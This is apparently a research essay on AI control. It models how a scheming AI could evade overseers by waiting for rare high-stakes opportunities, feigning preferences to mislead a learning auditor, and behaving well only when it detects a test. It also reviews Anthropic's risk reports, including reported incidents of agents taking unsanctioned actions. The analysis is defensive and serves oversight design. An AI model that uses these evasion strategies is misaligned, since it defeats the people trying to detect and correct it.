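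Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2017) studied this kind of switching with image classifiers in *MTDeep*. Switching works when an input designed to fool one classifier fails against the others, a property they call *differential immunity*. They trained three differently built networks to recognise handwritten digits and prepared altered images aimed at each. The best attack fooled even the most robust single network 88% of the time. Choosing among the three with equal probability cut this to 76%, and choosing with calculated probabilities cut it to about 70%. Images that fooled one network often fooled the others, despite their different designs.

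Switching can also weaken a defence. After the researchers trained the networks to resist such images, the best attack fooled the strongest network 20% of the time. On their figures, choosing equally among all three raises the rate to 23%, because the weaker networks then handle two thirds of the images. The best mixture uses the strongest network about 60% of the time and one other for the rest, which lowers the rate to 16%. An overseer that rotates its monitors just for variety could easily make the same mistake of using the weaker ones too often.

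The more mistakes the monitors share, the less there is to gain. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out a formula for how often two checkers both accept the same false claim. If they wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their errors is *r*, the answer is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *r* × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

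Suppose two monitors wrongly accept 10% and 5% of false claims. If their errors are independent, both accept 0.5% of false claims. A correlation of 0.3 raises this share to 2.5%, and it can't exceed 5%, the error rate of the better monitor. Switching between the monitors can't reduce this share, because an attempt that both would miss gets through whichever one the overseer picks.

Monitors from different developers can still make the same mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families on true and false claims. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the models' internal judgements, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so an overseer should test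 the pair it plans to use rather than assume that choosing different developers is enough. The study measured ordinary mistakes on fixed claims, whereas a scheming model could choose attempts that it believed both monitors would miss.

Replacing a monitor also does little if the model has learned nothing about the old one. The monitors most worth replacing are ones the model could have learned about in training or from documents, and the replacement must have different weaknesses.

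An attacker may also learn the rule for choosing the next check. Winterrose, Carter and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Attacker Strategy Development Against Moving Target Cyber Defenses*, simulated attackers that adapted to a defender switching between computer platforms. One defender chose each platform at random, while the other always tried to make the next one as different as possible. Against the second defender, the attackers learned to concentrate on the platform least like the others, presumably because the rule kept returning to it. Maximising the differences worked better than random choice in short contests but worse in long ones. An overseer that expects to keep the same few monitors for years should therefore be wary of always switching to the one least like the last.

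## How a strategic opponent responds to an adapting overseer

A scheming model that reasons strategically would take into account how repairs, audits and changing defences affect what it can expect from an attempt. For example, if the overseer withdraws every copy after catching the model once, the model has a reason to pass up small opportunities and wait for a large one. The overseer then sees fewer attempts with more at stake in each.

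### Saving an advantage for a large stake

*The Rational Timing of Surprise* (Axelrod, 1979) studies this choice in international conflict. A government that has cracked an enemy's code or turned an enemy spy into a double agent risks revealing that advantage whenever it uses it. It has to decide whether the current event is important enough to justify the risk or whether to save the advantage for a later one.

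Axelrod illustrates the choice with a dice game. The figures match a game in which each roll costs $3.50 and the player can stop at any time and collect $3 for every spot on the last roll. A player who accepts any roll makes $7 on average. Waiting for a three or better makes $8.25 on average, the most any policy can, while holding out for a six loses $3. The best policy is to set a threshold and accept the first roll that meets it.

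*Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) applies the idea to secret flaws in an opponent's software. It describes each flaw by two probabilities. *Stealth* is the chance that the flaw will still work next period if the attacker uses it now, and *persistence* is the chance that it will still work if the attacker does not use it. Low stealth, high persistence and rare events with very large stakes all favour waiting.

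One of Axelrod and Iliev's cases is China's halt of rare-earth exports in 2010, after Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler. China supplied 97% of the world's rare-earth exports, and Japan released the captain within three days. But Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere, so the same threat could not work again. Axelrod and Iliev think China should have saved it for something more important.

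A scheming model's advantage might be a weakness in the safeguards that it knows about and the overseer doesn't. The overseer then has some control over stealth, because stealth depends on how reliably the overseer notices an attempt and repairs the weakness.

### Working out the threshold

Suppose the model gets one opportunity per period, with a stake equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The model keeps its advantage until it uses it, and the advantage survives each use with probability *S*. The discount factor is 0.95, so a gain in the next period is worth 95% of the same gain now. This discount could reflect a 5% chance each period that the developer retires the model for unrelated reasons.

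Let *V* be the value of the advantage before the model sees the current stake. If the model uses the advantage at stake *s*, it can expect *s* + 0.95*SV*. If it waits, it can expect 0.95*V*. Using the advantage is better when *s* is above the threshold

*T* = 0.95(1 − *S*)*V*

The model can always get 0.95*V* by waiting. When the stake is above *T*, using the advantage adds *s* − *T* to that. This happens with probability 1 − *T*, and the average addition is then (1 − *T*)/2. Therefore

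*V* = 0.95*V* + (1 − *T*)²/2

which gives *V* = 10(1 − *T*)². Putting this into the formula for the threshold leaves

*T* = 9.5(1 − *S*)(1 − *T*)²

If the advantage survives half the time, this becomes 4.75*T*² − 10.5*T* + 4.75 = 0, and the threshold is the solution between 0 and 1, about 0.63. If it never survives, the equation is 9.5*T*² − 20*T* + 9.5 = 0, and the threshold is about 0.72.

If the discount comes entirely from the chance of retirement, *V* is also the total harm the overseer can expect, counting each use as harm equal to its stake:

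| Chance that the advantage survives a use | Threshold | Expected number of uses | Average stake when used | Expected total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.37 | 5.7 | 0.69 | 3.93 |
| 50% | 0.63 | 1.6 | 0.82 | 1.34 |
| 0% | 0.72 | 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.76 |

A stronger reaction is still worth having here, because total harm falls even though each attempt is more serious.

Paulson and Griffin, in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, argue that the original model defines stakes too poorly to be useful, since people in a polarised political setting treat every situation as high-stakes. They also argue that tomorrow's stakes should depend on today's, and that the model leaves out what an attacker loses after discovery. In their own model, an attacker whose gains and losses are constant or shrink steadily should act at once or never, because waiting helps only if a better opportunity might come along.

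The example can also include their point about losses. Suppose the advantage never survives a use, and the model also loses 0.2 each time it uses it. The threshold rises from 0.72 to 0.76. The expected number of uses falls very slightly and the average stake rises very slightly, so the expected harm stays at 0.76. A moderate penalty therefore has almost no effect on the expected harm from a model that can choose when to act, although a penalty of 1 or more would deter it completely.

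Routine changes to the defence, by contrast, make waiting risky. If re-randomisation has a 20% chance each period of destroying an unused advantage, the model's threshold for acting falls from 0.72 to 0.46, so it acts sooner and for a smaller gain. The expected harm falls from 0.76 to 0.61.

### Misleading an overseer that learns

An overseer can use a model's past behaviour to decide where to look, but a strategic model can choose its behaviour with that in mind. In the earlier two-task example, the overseer could choose the best audit rates only because it knew that an unchecked violation was worth 3 to the model on the first task and 1 on the second.

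*Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) uses the same numbers for a defender that has to learn these values from an attacker's choices. If the attacker consistently acts as though the first target were also worth only 1, the defender learns to protect each target half the time. The attacker then attacks the first and gains 1.5 on average, instead of 0.75, and the defender's expected loss doubles. The defender cannot detect the deception, because an attacker that really did value both targets equally could make the same choices.

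They prove that an attacker can always get its best possible result by leading the defender to the strategy that is best against the worst possible attacker. The defender could have worked out that strategy without observing any attacker, so it gained nothing by learning. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) extends this work to games with infinitely many possible payoffs and shows that the deceiver can always compute false preferences that are optimal for it, or nearly so.

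These results depend on the defender taking the attacker's behaviour at face value. If the defender in the example protected the second target 49% of the time instead of 50%, the attacker would have to attack that target to keep up the pretence. It would gain only about 0.5 there, so it would do better to be honest. In simulations by Gan and colleagues, ignoring deception usually did the defender little harm. It did much more harm when the possible attackers included one whose interests were directly opposed to the defender's, and an overseer worried about scheming has to consider that possibility.

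An attacker also gives up immediate gains when it hides what it wants. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deception in Finitely Repeated Security Games*, simulated contests of two or three rounds and found that attackers deceived more when there were more targets and less when the defender could protect nearly all of them. Defenders lost heavily when they ignored the possibility of deception and far less when they allowed for it.

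A deceiver can also build up an expectation and then break it. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a pool shark who plays badly until somebody bets money. In the paper, the opponent predicts the deceiver's next move from how often the deceiver has made each move before. The deceiver can gain arbitrarily more by deceiving this opponent than by announcing the best fixed mixed strategy and keeping to it. It can also gain nothing extra. In the paper's example of this, one action is best for the opponent whatever the deceiver does, so the deceiver's past behaviour doesn't affect the opponent's choice.

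### A minimum audit rate

An overseer can get similar protection by committing to a minimum audit rate that does not depend on past conduct. In the earlier example, the model has 1 to gain and 9 to lose, so any audit rate above 10% deters it. If the overseer starts at 20% and halves the rate after every clean month, it will audit only 5% of actions in the third month. The model can therefore behave for two months and then violate with an expected gain of 0.5 each time. With a minimum rate of 11%, good behaviour can never lower the rate enough to make a violation worthwhile. The overseer can still audit more when something looks suspicious.

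The sensible compromise is to fix part of the audit budget in advance and let the overseer move the rest in response to what it sees. The fixed part is wasted if the model is harmless, but fixing the whole budget would also be wasteful, because the overseer would then ignore the model's behaviour completely. Gan and colleagues note that methods which use no learned information are immune to manipulation but produce weaker strategies.

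A single minimum audit rate for all tasks can be too low to deter violations on the most dangerous ones. If a violation on some rare task were worth 50 to the same model, the overseer would have to audit 85% of those tasks to deter it. The minimum therefore has to be higher for tasks where a violation is worth more to the model.

Some theoretical work supports announcing the rates. Nguyen and colleagues studied a small game with two targets, two possible types of attacker and one guard, in which the defender commits to its protection probabilities in each round. They proved that this game has an equilibrium where the attacker never sacrifices an immediate gain to mislead the defender. They have not shown this for larger games.

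### Tests of a model that reasons strategically

Kovařík and colleagues argue that developers should design tests on the assumption that a model may understand its situation and reason about it, because otherwise results will become less informative as models improve. They want developers who base a safety argument on tests to write the argument as a game, so that others can see what they are assuming about the model.

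Their earlier example, with 1,000 tests followed by 10,000 real tasks, assumed that the model couldn't tell the two apart. They also consider a model that sometimes sees an unmistakable sign that a task is real. If such signs are common enough, the model's best strategy is to behave perfectly whenever it sees none, so the developer learns nothing from testing it.

In the 1,000-test example, "common enough" turns out to be surprisingly rare. Let *Q* be the share of real tasks that carry a sign, and let *p* be the model's rate of misbehaviour when it sees none. Assume that tests carry no signs of their own. The model's expected gain is

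(1 − *p*)^1,000 × 10,000[*Q* + (1 − *Q*)*p*]

Raising *p* slightly above zero gives the model a gain on the unmarked tasks proportional to 1 − *Q*. It also risks failing a test and losing the marked tasks, which would set it back 1,000*Q* on the same scale. The risk outweighs the gain whenever *Q* is above 1/1,001. If one real task in a hundred is marked, the model passes every test, even if there are a million, and then misbehaves on about 100 real tasks, ten times as many as when it couldn't tell tests from real tasks.

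When the signs appear in tests rather than in real tasks, a task without a sign is probably real, and the model may misbehave on it. Adding tests can then be worthwhile, because tests without signs may catch the misbehavior. A developer should therefore find out whether its model can see signs of tests or signs of real tasks before adding more tests.

Some people would rather wait for clearer evidence of scheming before working on this. Kovařík and colleagues reply that people might not detect scheming as soon as it occurs, and that defences take time to develop. Others worry that testing will fail for much more capable systems and create a false sense of safety. Kovařík and colleagues treat this as an open question. They also warn against trusting conclusions from simple games whose assumptions may not match reality.

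### What a quiet period shows

The largest stakes are hard to imitate in a test, because a developer can't put a real critical system at risk to see what the model does. A patient model would wait for those stakes. Axelrod and Iliev warn defenders against judging their vulnerability by what happens when stakes are low or moderate. Axelrod had earlier suggested that leaders may be most overconfident about predicting an opponent when the stakes become large.

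A record without a detected attempt is stronger evidence against scheming if a scheming model would have acted often. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 50% chance that its model is scheming, and expects to notice half of all attempts. If a scheming model would make an attempt on 1% of tasks, 1,000 tasks without a detected attempt lower the probability of scheming to less than 1%. If it would act only on an opportunity that arises once in 10,000 tasks, the same record lowers the probability only to 49%.

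Rare large stakes can make the record even less informative. In the threshold example, suppose one opportunity in a hundred has a stake of 100, while the others still have stakes between 0 and 1. If the model always loses its advantage after using it once, it ignores every ordinary opportunity. It would do the same for any rare stake above about 6.3. With a 5% chance of retirement each period, there is an 83% chance that the developer retires the model before a large opportunity arrives, in which case the model has a clean record even though it was waiting to act.

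A quiet period is still good evidence that a model doesn't make mistakes often or give in to small opportunities. It is weak evidence about how the model would behave when much more is at stake, so it shouldn't be the main reason for giving the model access to something dangerous.

### Limiting the largest stakes

In the example with the rare stake of 100, the expected harm is 16.8, compared with 0.76 when no such opportunity exists. A harsher repair policy can't reduce this harm, because the model already loses its advantage after one use. Blocking half of the attempts at the large stake would halve the expected harm to 8.4, and so would halving the stake.

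Limits on stakes also help when no single opportunity stands out. If the advantage survives half of its uses and all stakes lie between 0 and 1, the expected harm is 1.34. Always detecting and repairing the weakness after one use reduces this to 0.76, limiting the harm any action can do to 0.5 reduces it to 0.88, and doing both reduces it to 0.48. The limit also lowers the threshold from 0.63 to 0.42, so the model makes its first attempt sooner, when less is at risk and the overseer can still learn from it.

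Axelrod makes a similar point about treaties. If the parties withdraw their forces in stages of roughly equal importance, neither side ever has much more than usual to gain by breaking the agreement. An AI developer could likewise divide a sensitive job into steps that need separate approval, or withdraw an agent's access to a critical system as soon as a task ends. These limits make the model less useful, and they fail if it can combine many small permissions into a large one. But they work even if the overseer doesn't know whether the model is scheming.

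### Whether models are patient or coordinated enough

All of this assumes an opponent that can pass up a gain now for a larger one later, and the evidence that models do this is mixed. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) ran tournaments of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. One of OpenAI's models often mentioned that a match might soon end, yet usually cooperated. It cooperated every time in a tournament where each round had a 75% chance of being the last, although even a player who cared about the future would have had little reason to.

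*Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions* (2025) found that in one of its games, every model chose deception over confession every time, without being told to deceive. This shows that the models readily deceive in a short game, but not that they would wait through hundreds of tasks before doing so. Both studies tested models from 2025, and newer models can pursue a task for many hours.

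To follow a threshold policy, a model only has to judge whether the present stake is high enough. It doesn't have to remember how long it has waited or keep track of a plan, so a new session with no memories could do it. But the judgment depends on what other opportunities are likely to arise, and a model that sees one task at a time may often misjudge those.

The overseer benefits if models turn out to be impatient. With a discount factor of 0.5 instead of 0.95, the threshold for using an advantage that is always lost after one use falls from 0.72 to 0.27, so the model would reveal itself early, over something fairly small.

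Coordination is a weaker objection. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) tested more than 20 models and found that they often matched or beat people at coordinating without communication, though they consistently failed when a task required numerical common sense or cultural knowledge. Copies of one model can coordinate more easily, since they will tend to apply the same threshold without having to agree on one. But every copy has to keep to it. If each of a hundred copies had an independent 1% chance of acting too soon, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did, and catching that one could expose them all.

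The overseer can't rely on scheming models staying impatient, partly because catching the impatient ones leaves the patient ones in use. Suppose half of all scheming models would act on any stake above 0.27 and the other half only on stakes above 0.72. After five periods without an attempt, 99% of the scheming models still in use would be patient.

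## How AI developers' risk assessments count attempts

Anthropic's published case for using its models depends partly on how many attempts a scheming model would need to cause catastrophic harm. In four reports between October 2025 and August 2026, the company argued that a dangerous model would probably give itself away first. This argument is strong for a model that tries often and much weaker for one that waits for a single good opportunity. Clean test results and samples of transcripts, which developers use as evidence, are also less informative about a model that waits.

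### From clumsy models to repeated attempts

The first report was a pilot in which Anthropic (2025) asked whether its model Claude Opus 4 might act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic found the evidence strongly reassuring about harm that would take long, reliable and well-hidden work, but less so about harm that a single action could do. Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks lasting more than tens of minutes, and it couldn't reliably hide its actions on complex tasks.

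A plan with many steps is harder to hide than a plan with one. If each step has a 95% chance of going unnoticed, a 50-step plan has only an 8% chance of staying hidden throughout. Anthropic accepted that Opus 4 might still do something clearly misaligned in rare, isolated situations.

The pilot also relied on repair. Anthropic expected that, in many cases, the model would fail at any one kind of sabotage often enough for staff to notice and add safeguards against it. This assumes the model fails before it succeeds. Anthropic found it hardest to rule out the threat that the model would leak company secrets to damage its developer, which might require only one action. Anthropic also considered this threat the furthest removed from catastrophe.

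Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) presented *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as practice for obligations that the company's safety policy might later impose. They published it with an internal review and an external one by METR, a research group that tests AI models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the report's claims that the risk was very low but not negligible and that this assessment would apply to later models within certain limits. METR saw the passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. Anthropic clarified parts of the report in response to the two reviews.

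An argument that relies on a model's clumsiness stops holding as models become less clumsy, so it matters which later models the pilot's conclusion covers. Anthropic extended it to Opus 4.1, but not to Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5. In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assessed Opus 4.6, which was highly capable, though not fully reliable, at many tasks that would take a human specialist hours. The report concentrated on the possibility that a model has dangerous goals across a wide range of ordinary interactions. Such a model would have many opportunities to act on those goals, but also to reveal them.

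Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) covers Claude Mythos Preview, which could do many tasks that would take a specialist days. It separates the chance that a model attempts something harmful from the chance that the attempt succeeds. It also considers a model that decides it must not be caught and therefore does nothing harmful, or nothing that people would notice for months. Anthropic agreed that a clean record would not be enough to rule out such a model. It thought that models up to Opus 4.6 were very unlikely to adopt this strategy without earlier warning failures. For Mythos Preview, it gave less weight to experience with older models because the jump in ability was unusually large.

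The April report also warns that multiplying the chance of an attempt by the chance of success can underestimate the risk, because a model may misbehave only in rare situations that also happen to be good opportunities. Suppose a harmful action would succeed on 100 of 10,000 tasks and fail on the rest, and the model attempts one on 100 tasks, so both rates are 1%. The model succeeds once on average if it picks those tasks at random, but 100 times if the tasks that trigger its misbehaviour are the same 100 on which it would succeed. Anthropic expects such coincidences to be rare but possible.

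In the August report, repeated attempts became an explicit step in the argument. The report was published on 14 August and covers the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that one of the report's claims has four steps: a model that took harmful actions would probably make several attempts, many of them would probably happen where Anthropic monitors its models, Anthropic would probably detect at least one, and it would then probably stop the harm.

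| Report | Main model | Rating of the risk | Where the number of attempts enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Opus 4 | Very low, not negligible | Complex sabotage would fail visibly |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Very low, not negligible | The main concern is goals that affect many interactions |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than before | Earlier failures would give a warning |
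| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and an unreleased model | Low | Repeated attempts would lead to a catch |

### Caught at least once, or caught in time

A chain of likely steps can be much less likely to hold than any one of them. If each of the four steps in the August argument has a 90% chance of holding when the previous ones do, all four have about a 66% chance of holding.

It also matters whether the overseer catches an attempt before one succeeds. Suppose gaps in monitoring and review mean that the overseer catches only 7.5% of attempts. Over a hundred attempts, it is almost certain to catch at least one. But if each attempt also has a 2% chance of success, the formula for an overseer that withdraws the model at the first catch gives the model a 21% chance of succeeding before then.

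Anthropic limits this claim to threats it can reverse, which partly addresses the problem. If a model hides a flaw in a program and keeps trying to add more, catching a later one can lead engineers back to the first. For irreversible threats, such as a model copying its weights elsewhere, Anthropic argues separately that it would probably intervene before the harm occurred. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was unconvinced that Anthropic could reliably stop a future model from copying itself out, and saw no reason to assume that the company could limit the damage afterwards.

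The first step, that the model would try several times, depends on what kind of misalignment it has. The claim covers misalignment that Anthropic already knows about and misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. If an ordinary kind of task triggers the harmful behaviour, the model will probably repeat it whenever that kind of task comes up. But Mowshowitz points out that the context might be a situation in which the model has a lot to gain. Such a model could behave like the patient one in the earlier threshold example, which made fewer than one attempt on average before its developer retired it. The four-step argument gives little assurance about a model like this.

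Mowshowitz also doubts that developers would recognise scheming if they caught it. Developers already see misbehaviour that they tolerate because the model seems to be trying to finish its task. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reported rare violations of this kind and no sign of long-term strategic deception. Developers would treat a scheming model's failed attempt as a warning only if it looked different from these cases.

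The difficulty of telling a real attempt from overeager work could delay detection even with good monitoring. Anthropic's researchers manually review about 50 cases a week that their monitors have flagged. Suppose one in a hundred of these is a real attempt, and reviewers can distinguish it from overeager work one time in ten. They would then recognise a real attempt about once every twenty weeks. The objection is serious, though it applies less to an action that has no innocent explanation.

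Another objection is that Claude models broke into real systems during evaluations and Anthropic didn't notice until it searched its records. Mowshowitz therefore asks whether Anthropic would notice a dangerous model. The office of US Rep. Casar makes the same criticism in a letter, writing that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The incidents are clear evidence that detection was poor during those evaluations, but weaker evidence about detection for Anthropic's internal coding agents, which it monitored more closely.

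All four steps also depend on the August report's earlier claim that Anthropic's models are unlikely to be good at secretly undermining oversight. If that claim is false, a model might avoid monitored settings, look harmless where it is monitored and mislead the people investigating it. The steps would then tend to fail together. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail too. He thinks the claim about undermining oversight is probably true for now, but would be inclined to rate the overall risk as medium.

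Anthropic says only that it is "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from a model with hidden dangerous goals across most situations. It relies mainly on such a model being very unlikely to exist. Mowshowitz thinks even "somewhat likely" is too optimistic, because Anthropic would already have failed to detect the model. The August report also lacked an outside check like the one METR gave the pilot. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that can request an external review, had not asked for one.

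### What a run of clean tests can show

Tests can set an upper bound on the chance that an attempt succeeds, but the bound is looser than people might expect. Most of the control evaluations in Anthropic's pilot score one attempt at a time and count an attempt as failed if a monitor catches it. One evaluation scores a whole deployment, in which the model needs to succeed at least once.

Suppose a stand-in attacker makes 300 independent attempts and all of them fail. If each attempt's chance of success is *p*, a run of 300 failures has probability (1 − *p*)^300. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%:

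*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300)

This upper limit is about 1%. If the true chance were higher, fewer than one in twenty such runs would be clean. The limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of tests.

A model with 100 independent attempts at this upper limit would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. More generally, after *n* clean tests, the upper bound on its chance of succeeding within *k* attempts is

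1 − 0.05^(*k*/*n*)

| Clean tests | Upper bound for 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10% | 63% | Nearly 100% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

The bound depends on the ratio of tests to attempts. To keep it at 5%, an overseer needs about 58 clean tests for every attempt the model might make, or about 5,800 for a model that might make 100 attempts. Lowering the bound to 1% would take nearly 30,000 clean tests for the same model.

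These are upper limits, and the actual chance could be far lower. If the overseer had considered every value of *p* from 0 to 1 equally likely before testing, the 300 clean tests would leave a 25% chance of at least one success in the next hundred attempts. An overseer with good reasons besides the tests to think that *p* is tiny would arrive at a lower figure.

The 300 attempts may also provide less information than 300 independent tests would. Suppose they consist of ten methods tried thirty times each, and each method either always works or never does. The overseer has then learned about only ten methods, and the upper bound on the chance that a new method from the same range works is 26% instead of 1%. Testing an eleventh method would teach the overseer more than another thirty repetitions of the first ten.

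A bound also applies only to what the tests covered. Anthropic issued a corrected version of its April *Alignment Risk Update* three days after releasing it. One correction clarified that staff had tested only one key component of a training monitor. Such a test could make the whole monitor look stronger or weaker than it is, because the other components may fail in ways the test never examined or catch what the tested one misses.

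Testing again after each repair gives a developer more chances to get a good result by luck. A developer that finds a successful attack will normally fix the weakness and run the tests again. Suppose the repairs don't work and every attempt still has a 1% chance of success. A set of 300 tests then has about a 5% chance of showing no successes, and over ten rounds of repairs and tests, the chance of getting at least one such set is about 40%. A developer that publishes a result of "no successes in 300 tests" should therefore also report how many earlier rounds it ran and what happened in them.

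If one of 300 tests succeeds rather than none, the upper bound on the success rate per attempt rises from 1% to about 1.6%, and the upper bound on the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts rises from 63% to 79%. These changes are moderate, but the one success may still be far more useful to the developer than none, because it shows what to repair.

### What a sample of transcripts can catch

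Once a model is in use, an overseer can look for real attempts by having a monitor read a sample of transcripts. The August report gives several sampling rates, which Mowshowitz summarises, and ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) presents them in the same form. Anthropic's lowest rate specifically for tool use is 0.2%, which applies to internal traffic outside the main categories. One monitor reads a quarter of the potentially important actions by the most common coding agents. Another covers all responses with extended reasoning from the most common agent setups. About half of the text from agents reaches the more thorough monitor at some point.

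It is therefore wrong to say that Anthropic monitors only 0.2% of what its models do. Ai.rud.is goes further and says that all the incidents behind the higher risk rating happened in traffic sampled at that rate. This is hard to reconcile with its own account, which names a test by the UK's AI Security Institute as the main cause of the higher rating. The institute ran that test itself, while the published rates describe monitoring of Anthropic's internal use.

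For example, a monitor that reads a random 0.2% of transcripts has a 0.2% chance of reading any particular one. If there are *b* bad transcripts, it misses them all with probability 0.998^*b*. Its chance of reading at least one reaches 95% when there are about 1,500 bad transcripts.

| Sampling rate | Chance of missing 1 bad transcript | Chance of missing all of 100 | Chance of missing all of 1,500 | Bad transcripts needed for a 95% chance of reading one |
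|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75% | Practically 0% | Practically 0% | 11 |
| 5% | 95% | 0.6% | Practically 0% | 59 |
| 0.2% | 99.8% | 82% | 5% | 1,497 |

Sampling therefore works better against harm that takes many actions. If a model has to corrupt thousands of experiments to achieve anything, the monitor will probably read some of them, even at a sampling rate of 0.2%. But it will almost certainly miss a single harmful action, and if it does read that action, it will usually be too late to prevent the damage, because it reviews actions only after they happen. To prevent harm from a single action, the overseer needs a safeguard that checks every action before it takes effect.

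Sampling is most likely to reach gradual harm, which is often the hardest kind to recognise. If the monitor detects only 5% of the deliberately poor experiments it reads, its chance of catching any one of them falls from 0.2% to 0.01%, and it would take about 30,000 of them to give a 95% chance of catching at least one. Anthropic's four-step claim excludes this gradual underperformance. The company argues separately that such underperformance is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself and that people could catch it.

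If a monitor reads 0.2% of transcripts and finds nothing wrong, there could still be up to about 1,500 bad ones, by the same 95% standard, whether the developer has a million transcripts or a billion. The largest plausible share of bad transcripts shrinks as the total grows, but the risk of decisive harm depends on their number.

A low percentage can still amount to many cases. Anthropic says the violations it found in Mythos 5.1's internal use occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. If a model produces 100 million responses, 0.01% of them is 10,000. A developer that publishes a rate should also publish the total number of responses, so that readers can estimate the number of cases.

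An overseer can improve its odds of catching a harmful action, without reading more, by choosing which transcripts to read. Suppose there are a million transcripts, 10,000 of which involve access to something sensitive, and the overseer can read 2,000. If it samples uniformly, each transcript has a 0.2% chance of being read. If it reads 1,900 of the sensitive ones and 100 of the others, each sensitive transcript has a 19% chance and each of the others has about a 0.01% chance. But a harmful action in a transcript the overseer considered safe is then about twenty times less likely to be read than under uniform sampling. Mowshowitz argues that every output should keep some random chance of review, however harmless it looks. Applied to transcripts, this argument supports a minimum audit rate.

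Sampling activity for review cannot catch attempts that were never recorded. Ai.rud.is describes an incident in the August report in which an agent working outside Anthropic's monitoring deleted a large number of jobs on a sensitive computing cluster. People found out because the jobs had disappeared. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it cannot confirm this without a monitoring record. In another case, filters against biological misuse were off for some contractors' traffic for almost a year. The same setting stopped the system from recording what the filters would have flagged, so a count of zero alerts from that period would have been meaningless. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

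### What a full estimate needs

To estimate the chance that a model ever succeeds, an overseer would need more than a bound from tests or a sampling rate. The overseer would also have to estimate several things that Anthropic's reports discuss mostly without numbers.

- **Opportunities.** The overseer needs the number of occasions on which the model could do serious harm and might choose to. The number of tasks is a poor substitute, since most tasks offer no such occasion.
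- **Correlation.** The overseer needs to know how far attempts succeed or fail together, and whether the model tends to act when its chances are good.
- **Detection delay.** The overseer needs to know how many attempts the model can make before anyone responds. In the three months or so that Anthropic took to discover its April incident, a model with one opportunity a week would have had about 13, while a thousand copies with one each would have had 13,000.
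- **The effect of repair.** The estimate has to include how often a catch leads to a repair and how much the repair lowers the odds. New tests should measure the second part, because results from before the repair describe a system that no longer exists.

The British test is a small example of correlation. According to ai.rud.is, the institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and ten runs led to unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Those ten runs contained 19 actions. An estimate that treated the actions as independent would have predicted about 18 affected runs instead of ten. Some of the clustering of actions in the same runs is due to differences between models, since 17 of the actions came from Mythos 5.

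An invented example shows how much these inputs can change the answer. Suppose a model has 2,000 opportunities, uses every one until somebody stops it, and has an average chance of success of 0.1% per attempt. Each row below keeps the assumptions of the row above except where it replaces one:

| Assumption | Chance of ever succeeding |
|---|---|
| Attempts are independent and nobody detects them | 86% |
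| There is an even chance of a weakness that gives each attempt a 0.2% chance; otherwise all fail | 49% |
| The overseer catches 1% of attempts and withdraws the model at once | 8% |
| The withdrawal comes 50 attempts late | 12% |
| Instead of withdrawing the model, the overseer makes a repair 50 attempts after a catch, which halves the odds each time | 22% |

The average chance for a first attempt is 0.1% in every row, so a developer could report the same test result for each. Supporting even that figure would take about 3,000 clean, independent tests.

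Developers can plant violations to measure other inputs, such as the catch rate and the length of the delay, as well as to check whether audits still work. If the true catch rate is 1%, audits would catch about ten of a thousand planted violations, enough to distinguish that rate from 0.1%. The number of opportunities is harder to measure because it depends on which risks the model would take.
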